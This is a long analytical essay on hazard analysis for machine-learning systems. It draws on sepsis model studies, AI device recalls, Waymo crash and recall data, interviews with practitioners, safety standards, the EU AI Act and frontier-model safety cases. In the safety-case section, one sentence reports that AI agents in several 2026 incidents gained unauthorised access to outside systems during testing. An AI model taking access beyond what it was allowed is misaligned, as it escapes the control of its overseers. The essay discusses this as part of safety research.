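Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

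| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7 to 14 percent | 13 to 26 percent |

The new version did better at every site. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original. However quickly a developer corrects a model, the correction protects patients only after their hospital installs it.

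The 60 percent figure leaves out some patients. The new version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught there from 60 to about 42 percent. The study also counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the figures omit cases that nobody recognised. The study did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

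The number of sepsis cases depends heavily on the definition used. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and counted 5,832 cases under one, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

### Recalls of medical devices

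Recall records cover many more products than the sepsis studies but contain less detail about each one. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices on the FDA's list with its recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent. These devices had 182 recalls in total, because the researchers counted each pairing of a device and a recall number separately. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause and accounted for 109 recalls.

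Of the 182 recalls, 79 came within a year of authorisation. Lee and colleagues put this at about double the rate for all devices that reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing product. Even so, they estimated that only 3.4 percent of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2 percent within five.

Devices without reported clinical validation (a test on patients or patient data) had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that had it (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This suggests that manufacturers could have found some of the faults before sale. It doesn't show that validation prevented recalls, since companies that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways.

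A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between recalls and the lack of a clinical study. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. They recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that devices with no information about a study had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as those with a study, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference.

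In the same study, the type of product mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of standalone software. Some of those recalls may have been unrelated to a learned model. Of the 43 recalled products, 12 had reports of problems with how people used the device, and 11 had reports of software faults. That fits the argument for analysing the whole system, though the numbers are small.

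A recall rate is the share of products recalled, so it is a poor measure of injuries. It also depends on how many people use each product. If a fault appears once in 10,000 scans, customers who run 5,000 scans a day will encounter it after about two days on average, while customers who run five a day will take more than five years. This may partly explain why publicly traded companies accounted for 92 percent of the recalls in Lee and colleagues' study, although they made 53 percent of the devices. The researchers suggest another explanation, pressure from investors to launch quickly, and call for further study. They also note that they could not count faults that companies fixed through ordinary software updates.

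### Reports of injured patients

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) cites a review that found at least 1,401 reports about devices using AI from 2021 to October 2025. Some describe errors that reportedly harmed no patients, such as prenatal ultrasound software mislabelling parts of a fetus.

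The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a system that helps surgeons navigate the sinuses. Its manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, about three years after the product went on sale. Before then, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* describes two patients who allegedly had strokes after damage to major arteries. At least one of the patients claims that the AI misled the surgeon.

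According to Gizmodo's *The last person you want handling your surgery is a hallucinating robot*, the company that now owns TruDi replied that the reports show only that a surgeon was using the system during the operation. The FDA likewise warns that such reports cannot be used to assign blame. The reports also don't show how many operations used the system. The yearly number of reports rose roughly ninefold, which would be alarming if the number of those operations had stayed the same, but the rate would not have changed if surgeons were using the system nine times as often.

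Reports can also undercount errors. When a model wrongly clears a patient's scan, the mistake is not immediately apparent, as a surgeon's slip during an operation would be. The patient goes home, and her doctors may never connect a later diagnosis with the software.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Records for driverless cars come closer to a true crash rate, mainly because Waymo publishes its mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in four cities. The results, published in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), show that the driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

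People often don't report minor crashes, while companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on a kerb ramp or car park entrance. To make the crash counts comparable, the IIHS researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Across all companies, they kept 22 percent of the 736 public-road crashes in which automation was engaged. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

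The comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles for Waymo and 222 billion miles for human drivers in the same places and years. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The true reduction is probably between about 60 and 76 percent, allowing only for chance variation in the count of 64 Waymo crashes. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to include adds uncertainty, but even if they should have included twice as many Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 37 percent below that of human drivers.

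The average combines very different results from different cities. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026, so a new study could give a more reliable estimate.

An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is Waymo's own analysis of its first 56.7 million driverless miles. It compared eleven types of crashes with benchmarks from police reports and state mileage figures. Waymo said the IIHS study validated this analysis, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The agreement is reassuring, but the two studies are not fully independent, because IIHS also relied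 on mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplied.

These findings do not apply to other companies. IIHS counted 50 likely police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but neither company had published its mileage, so outsiders cannot compare their safety records. Fifty million miles is also too few to compare death rates.

### School buses and flooded roads

A self-driving car can have a low crash rate and still handle one situation dangerously every time. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's system had by then driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

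Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The NTSB is investigating further incidents involving Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026.

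A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone does not affect the crash rate. Even if this fault did cause crashes, the rate would barely change. Suppose a fleet that drives two million miles a week had one extra crash every ten weeks because of the fault, and the victims were children getting on or off a bus. Waymo's rate would rise from 1.28 to 1.33 crashes per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 68 to 67 percent.

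On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a Texas road with a 40 mph limit. Nobody was hurt, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). The company recalled 3,791 vehicles, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators expected all of them to have the fault. This is a common-cause failure, because heavy rain could expose every Waymo car in a city to the same danger at once, whereas human drivers would make different decisions.

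Recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) describe cars that slow down but may not stop after detecting water they may be unable to cross. Waymo's engineers had evidently anticipated flooded roads, since the software detected them, but slowing down was not an adequate response on faster roads.

A single injury doesn't prove that a self-driving car drives worse than a person. NHTSA is investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo told Education Week (2026) that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, faster than its car did. NHTSA is examining how the car is meant to behave near schools at busy times, and an estimate of impact speed does not settle that question.

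### Why incident counts mislead

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI in general. The AI Incident Database groups press articles and other reports by incident, while the OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that searches news stories automatically. An analyst planning a hospital alert, for example, can use these collections to look up how other alerts have failed.

Their totals are much harder to interpret, because

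reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share that someone reports.

Suppose use of AI doubles in a year, the rate of incidents per use halves, and journalists become three times as likely to report an incident. Reported incidents then triple, although the actual number of incidents has not changed and each use has become safer.

What counts as one incident also varies, from a single wrong arrest to a faulty model in hundreds of hospitals. Counting reports is worse, because a famous case attracts many articles. For example, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), a press story about Epic improving its sepsis model, is filed in the AI Incident Database as another report on the original incident, so news of a repair increased the number of reports.

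Changes in reporting rules can also make systems appear to get safer. In 2025, NHTSA raised its damage threshold for reporting driverless car crashes, so fewer minor crashes now have to be reported. Someone who plotted the raw totals could mistake the effect of this change for an improvement in driving.

### The argument that delay costs lives

Delaying a system that is already safer than the people it would replace leaves the public exposed to the greater danger. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument about driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared releasing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They tested hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, and over several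 decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

The IIHS figures allow a rough estimate of how many crashes a shorter delay might add. Suppose Waymo planned to add two million miles a week and a review delayed this by 26 weeks. People would drive those 52 million miles instead and have about 145 more police-reportable crashes than Waymo's cars would. The estimate assumes that every driverless mile replaces a human one and that the cars do equally well in new places. The results from San Francisco and Austin give some reason to doubt the second assumption.

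Evidence that a machine learning system is safer than people is a serious objection to holding it back once it is finished, but a much weaker objection to hazard analysis during design, when nobody has that evidence yet. Waymo's cars had to drive tens of millions of miles on public roads before anyone could compare their safety with that of human drivers, and the first Epic sepsis model turned out to be far less accurate than its developer had reported.

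Analysis can also run alongside a staged release, and a team that knows of a hazard can often restrict the system only where the hazard arises. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving. If driving there at those times made up 2 percent of the planned miles, suspending it for 26 weeks would cause about three extra crashes instead of 145. Waymo took a similar approach to flooding, tightening the weather limits on its service and updating its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

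Some delays would remain. A team that starts its analysis late may have to hold back a finished product. A hazard may also be impossible to confine to certain streets or hours, as when a car sometimes fails to recognise pedestrians wherever it drives. The team must then release the whole system or none of it, and the right choice depends on how bad the hazard is compared with the risks of current practice.

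Careful testing can also delay a benefit. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's new sepsis model for five and a half months in 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. At one threshold that Dutta and colleagues examined, the model would have flagged about 4,800 patients with sepsis, typically more than three hours before anyone ordered cultures or gave antibiotics. Staff might have treated some of these patients earlier if they had seen the alerts. But the model would also have flagged about 37,000 patients without sepsis, and the hospitals did not yet know how their staff could cope with that many false alarms.

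### Missing information about hazard analysis

These records show that faults in learned systems often come to light after release, sometimes more than a year later. They provide much less evidence on whether an earlier hazard analysis would have helped. Neither recall study recorded whether the manufacturer had carried out such an analysis, when the analysis started or whether it listed the fault. The closest thing they measured was clinical validation, but a device can pass a clinical test even if nobody has considered how a nurse will respond to its alarms.

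A fault found after release can mean that nobody looked for the hazard, that analysts looked and missed it, or that they listed it but chose a weak safeguard. Waymo's response to flooded roads looks like a weak safeguard. Regulators could tell which explanation applies by asking for the relevant page of the hazard analysis with every recall.

Recalls, like accident investigations, leave out products that have caused no trouble, so researchers would also need the hazard logs of those products. Companies rarely publish these logs.

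## Studies of practice, standards and law

Because hazard logs are not published, researchers have mostly had to ask developers when they analyse hazards. People in technology companies, banks and government describe analysis that starts late or leaves out how staff will use the model, and they give similar reasons. Aviation and medical-device law requires earlier analysis, but most standards written specifically for machine learning are voluntary.

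### Whom researchers have asked

The largest study covers people whose job is to assess the risks of machine learning. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 of them at six companies between June and August 2022. Only two were engineers, and most dealt with social and ethical risks, such as unequal treatment of different groups. The interviewer took about five minutes to introduce each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed each for ten minutes. The participants' views of the methods are therefore first impressions.

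For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 professionals at 10 Dutch government organisations. Half worked for bodies that use machine learning and half for bodies that supervise its use. The researchers asked open questions about risks and ways to reduce them, then sorted 328 passages from the transcripts into themes.

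Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, studied two projects at Dutch banks in late 2021 and early 2022, one to look for financial crime and the other to choose customers for marketing emails. They interviewed 11 people connected with the projects, including data scientists, a privacy officer and staff who used the models' output. They also interviewed seven people from civil society groups and regulators. Neither project could injure anyone directly, but an unfounded suspicion of money laundering can harm a customer in other ways.

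For his 2018 thesis, Jacobs interviewed two experts to find out whether the problems he had found in the literature resembled their practical concerns. Daniël Heikoop worked on human control of automated driving, and Dick Nijen Twilhaar had long experience of safety at Shell. Jacobs concluded that the problems did resemble their concerns, but described the interviews as a short check and not a full validation. His account does not cover when companies in either industry begin hazard analysis.

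### Analysis that follows the model

The clearest account of a late start comes from the bank that was looking for financial crime. Its existing rules flagged too many harmless transactions, so data scientists trained a model to sort the alerts. According to Dobbe and Wolters, the analysts who investigate alerts joined the project only when the model was ready for testing. They struggled to understand its output because the data scientists had described its inputs in technical language, so the analysts had to write a document translating the descriptions.

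Another of the bank's models went live before anyone had tested it in the analysts' case management software. Some of its alerts arrived with no transactions attached.

At the bank, a second data scientist checked all code, an independent team validated each model before release, and staff reviewed the models' performance every month. But the validation team did not speak to the analysts or look for hazards in how the analysts would use the output. The bank had strict checks for new versions of a model but none for changes to its input data, which another department controlled.

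The bank wanted fewer false alarms because they wasted its analysts' time. Dobbe and Wolters note that nobody mentioned the effect on customers, although each false alarm meant investigating an innocent person. A hazard analysis would have started from possible losses, including harm to customers.

Many participants at the technology companies told Rismani and colleagues that they would benefit from using FMEA or STPA earlier in development. One researcher said that teams often work with data collected for another purpose, and could have guided the collection better if they had known the risks beforehand. Another participant had been given a month to produce a dataset for finding a product's weaknesses. Some of the fixes that reviewers recommend take months or years, so a team that hears about them just before a launch has a strong reason to postpone them.

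Developers may also lack suitable tools. *On developers’ practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems*, a thesis from Delft, compares research on hazardous failures with what developers do and finds too little technical support for identifying how a system might fail. It then develops a method and a user interface that help people diagnose failures in computer vision systems, but such tools are useful only once there is a model to examine.

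### Time, expertise and responsibility

Companies usually reward product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, so both teams may see hazard analysis as a delay. Participants from four of the six companies in the study by Rismani and colleagues described formal ethics reviews. These reviews have limited effect if teams can choose whether to take part, or if the reviewers have no power to act on what they find.

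Dutch officials told Delfos and colleagues that government bodies expect machine learning to save money quickly, but one manager said careful work needs a very big investment. Earlier overspending on computer projects had also made public bodies wary of large ones.

Few people understand both a model and the work it is meant to support. Several Dutch interviewees said that officials who are supposed to check a model's output often lack the training to do so. Some organisations rely on temporary consultants, who take their knowledge with them when they leave. One interviewee warned that when a model seems to work well, an organisation may be tempted to replace experienced staff with cheaper ones, after which nobody can do the task by hand. A product manager at one of the technology companies thought FMEA and STPA were so far from the engineering culture that firms would have to hire "an entirely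 new type of person".

Responsibility was unclear in all three settings. A product manager at a technology company asked who should check that test data are representative, the researchers who supply the data or the managers whose products depend on them. At the bank with the email project, nobody had officially defined who was responsible for the model and its output. An interviewee at a Dutch supervisory body pointed out that when several people share responsibility, each may assume that another has dealt with the problem. In one case, a citizen suffered repeated wrong decisions until the organisations involved met and discovered that one was misinterpreting data from another.

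Requiring more forms might not help. Several of the Dutch interviewees thought checklists encouraged people to tick boxes without considering the risks. Some also said that fear of public and political criticism made organisations reluctant to discuss mistakes, which would deprive a hazard analyst of useful information.

People disagree about whether the methods are an obstacle. Participants in Rismani and colleagues' study thought that FMEA and STPA would give their work a useful structure, but doubted how well the methods would suit models with no fixed use. Rismani and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning systems. The STPA trials on prescription scores and face recognition are evidence against the broadest version of that conclusion,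 because small teams completed those analyses. However, those teams included safety specialists and had more than a few minutes to learn the method.

### What the interviews leave open

None of these studies can establish how often developers start hazard analysis early. Rismani and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals from earlier participants. Most participants worked for large companies in North America, and they were mainly people whose job is to raise concerns. An engineer might say a review began on time when the reviewer felt it began too late.

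The account of the financial crime project is somewhat more reliable, because Dobbe and Wolters spoke to people who built the models and to an analyst who used them. But it concerns one bank several years ago. The researchers used what they learned to write guidelines for developers, but have not yet tested whether the guidelines improve anything.

Delfos and colleagues found that none of their interviewees mentioned explicit safety goals, a structure showing who controls what, or the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk. They regard these as important omissions. The warning seems reasonable, but the interviewers asked broadly about risks, and someone could fail to mention a safety procedure that their organisation has. The researchers also took their initial categories from Leveson's theory, so the fit they found between the interviews and the theory is less surprising.

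The studies are not fully independent either. Dobbe is an author of two of them, and Jacobs's interviews and the thesis on hazard diagnosis also come from Delft. Their similar findings are therefore weaker support than they would be if they came from separate groups.

A more direct study would take a random sample of projects and compare the date of the first entry in each hazard log with the date the team finalized the design. Interviews would still help explain why some teams started late.

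### What Jacobs found missing in 2018

Jacobs reviewed two widely used general standards. ISO 31000 is a guide to risk management for any organisation. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems and is the basis of more specific standards for cars, railways, machinery and the process industry. Jacobs concluded that neither dealt with wrong predictions by learned models.

IEC 61508 places hazard analysis among the opening steps of a project, before the safety requirements, but Jacobs argued that the standards' instructions were hard to follow for a learned model. Analysts must estimate the likelihood of each hazardous event, which nobody can do for a situation that no one has foreseen. They must also identify which components contribute to each event, but there may be no separate components to examine if one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

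The two standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" but gives little guidance on estimating uncertainty. IEC 61508 defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the definitions that Jacobs examined do not mention uncertainty. He recommended that both standards address uncertainty more clearly.

IEC 61508 does not let designers claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) of continuous operation. Jacobs objected that this rule assumes predictable behaviour, but it is more useful than he suggests because, like the British nuclear guidance on software, it gives a team a reason to add separate protection. Twilhaar described such an arrangement for a chemical reactor, where an independent device monitors the pressure and shuts the process down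 without the digital controller.

### What standards bodies have added

ISO 21448, the 2022 road vehicle standard, deals more directly with wrong predictions. Under the standard, engineers look for conditions that could cause one, such as low sun that blinds a camera. They then change the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive, and test the result. They also search for hazardous situations they do not yet know about and keep watching for new ones once the vehicle is in use.

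ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. Engineers start with hazards at the level of the whole vehicle and use them to derive safety requirements for the AI component and its data. For example, if a vehicle must not hit a child who steps out from behind a parked van, the training and test data need to include partly hidden children.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI in safety functions across industries. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing functional safety standards can cover, those that need additional methods, and those for which no known set of methods is sufficient. A team could use this classification before choosing a model, when it can still choose a simpler one.

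UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address but does not set a minimum for the product's performance on the road. Two companies could therefore both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

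In aviation and medicine, newer guidance on machine learning adds to older legal duties. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning recommends defining the operational domain, assessing safety during design and monitoring the system in service. For medical devices, ISO 14971 describes risk management from design to use. The FDA allows manufacturers to submit a plan for future changes to a model, including the tests they will perform and an assessment of the risks. Such plans partly address a problem that Jacobs raised in 2018, when he wrote that certification assumed a fixed medical device while learned models could keep changing.

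| Standard or sector | When hazard analysis takes place | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | From the specification of the vehicle's functions, then through testing and use | No, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Before engineers set requirements for the AI component, then again as evidence arrives | No, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No required stage | No, it contains guidance only |
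| UL 4600 | No single required stage, but the safety case must cover hazards before release and stay up to date | No, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| Aviation | Normally while engineers define the aircraft's functions | Safety assessment does; the concept paper on machine learning does not |
| Medical devices | During design, with updates during use | Risk management does in the EU, and US rules also require risk analysis; FDA guidance does not |

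According to the National Academies, the FAA generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while NHTSA more often gets involved near the end. An American carmaker can therefore have settled most of a design before NHTSA examines it.

### The European duty and its postponement

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires risk management for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in policing, employment, critical infrastructure and public benefits, as well as AI-based safety components in products such as some medical devices and machinery. Cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own sector laws.

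Article 9 requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must evaluate them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse, adopt suitable safeguards, and revise the analysis using information gathered after release.

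The article requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It sets no start date for the analysis, but this requirement is difficult to meet if providers wait until the design is finished. They must also test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. For a benefits score, they would have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable before testing the model.

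The duty to manage risk falls mainly on the provider, but it may know little about where people will use the system. Article 9 requires it to consider users' likely knowledge and training and the expected setting. Organisations that use high-risk systems have separate duties, including human oversight and monitoring. A hospital and its supplier could each meet their duties without working out together what happens on a particular ward when an alert is late.

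These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

The European Commission had proposed a delay because technical standards were late and some member states had not set up the authorities needed to enforce the law. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply without an agreed way to show that they had. A manufacturer might have paid for tests that a later standard made useless.

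Civil rights groups objected that the delay would leave people without protection while use of the systems spread. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. Postponing the start therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption. Systems for public authorities must still comply, but by a later deadline.

The shortage of standards is a better reason to delay fines or certification than to delay hazard analysis, because a provider does not need a finished standard to ask what happens to someone its model wrongly accuses. The new dates also leave less time than they seem to. If a system takes 18 months to develop and goes on sale in December 2027, its provider would have had to start hazard analysis by about June 2026 to include it from the beginning. If the interviewees are right about how companies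 reward their teams, many companies will wait for the legal deadline.

### Safety cases for frontier models

In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should make safety cases before they continue frontier training runs, in which they train their most capable models. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework ties its safety case reviews mainly to a later step, the release of models that reach certain capability thresholds, though it also covers some large internal uses.

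A good reason to start a safety case before release is that agents in several of the 2026 incidents gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. But a safety case written during training cannot rely on tests of the finished model, so it would have to depend more on evidence about earlier versions, how well the training environment is isolated and whether staff can stop the run.

OpenAI's position is a developer's statement about what ought to happen. It does not show that the company has produced adequate safety cases, or that an outside reviewer could stop a run by rejecting one. A company can also change its own policy more easily than it can change a legal duty. Published safety cases, with dates and the reviewers' objections, would be better evidence of practice.

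### Whether existing rules are enough

One argument for relying on existing sector rules is that hazards come from particular uses, not from machine learning in general. Aviation regulators understand the dangers of an aircraft's nose dropping, and medical regulators those of a missed tumour. Their rules already require analysis of these outcomes, whatever technology causes them. The whole-system theory behind STPA partly supports this argument, because a general AI law could draw attention to the model and away from the people and equipment around it. Another set of rules could also cost money and delay improvements without revealing new hazards.

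The National Academies accept part of this argument. They report that some sectors have procedures for safety software that people consider adequate for certain kinds of machine learning, though perhaps not for generative AI. But they conclude that safety-critical uses need new standards, regulations and testing methods, both within and across industries. They also find that government guidance on AI has made real progress but cannot by itself meet the strict requirements of these systems.

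The history of vehicle standards suggests that rules lag behind technology. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, four years before ISO 21448 appeared and six years before ISO/PAS 8800. But the company did not need either standard to ask whether a one-second braking delay left enough protection. The lack of an enforceable duty to complete a proper hazard analysis before testing on public roads probably mattered as much as the lack of technical guidance.

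Existing rules seem weakest where no sector regulator has traditionally examined safety. The Dutch parliament made the Data Protection Authority a watchdog for algorithms, but Delfos and colleagues report that parliament did not extend the authority's legal powers beyond data protection. Several other bodies had published reports on government algorithms, and it remained unclear how they divided responsibility. A benefits office could not rely on an early safety review like the one an aircraft manufacturer expects.

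A legal requirement for early hazard analysis is not enough either. Boeing worked under rules that required safety assessment from the start, yet it did not adequately reassess MCAS after making it more powerful. Requiring companies to update their analysis when a design changes may therefore matter as much as requiring them to start early.

The National Academies propose requiring manufacturers to demonstrate adequate safety before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to examine it after accidents. They also suggest reviews like those of research ethics boards, which examine the plan for an experiment on people before it begins and again as the plan changes. For a hospital alert, a similar board could ask to see the hazard analysis before the first trial and after each major update. The board would need members who understand both machine learning and hospital work, and the interviews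 suggest that such people are scarce.
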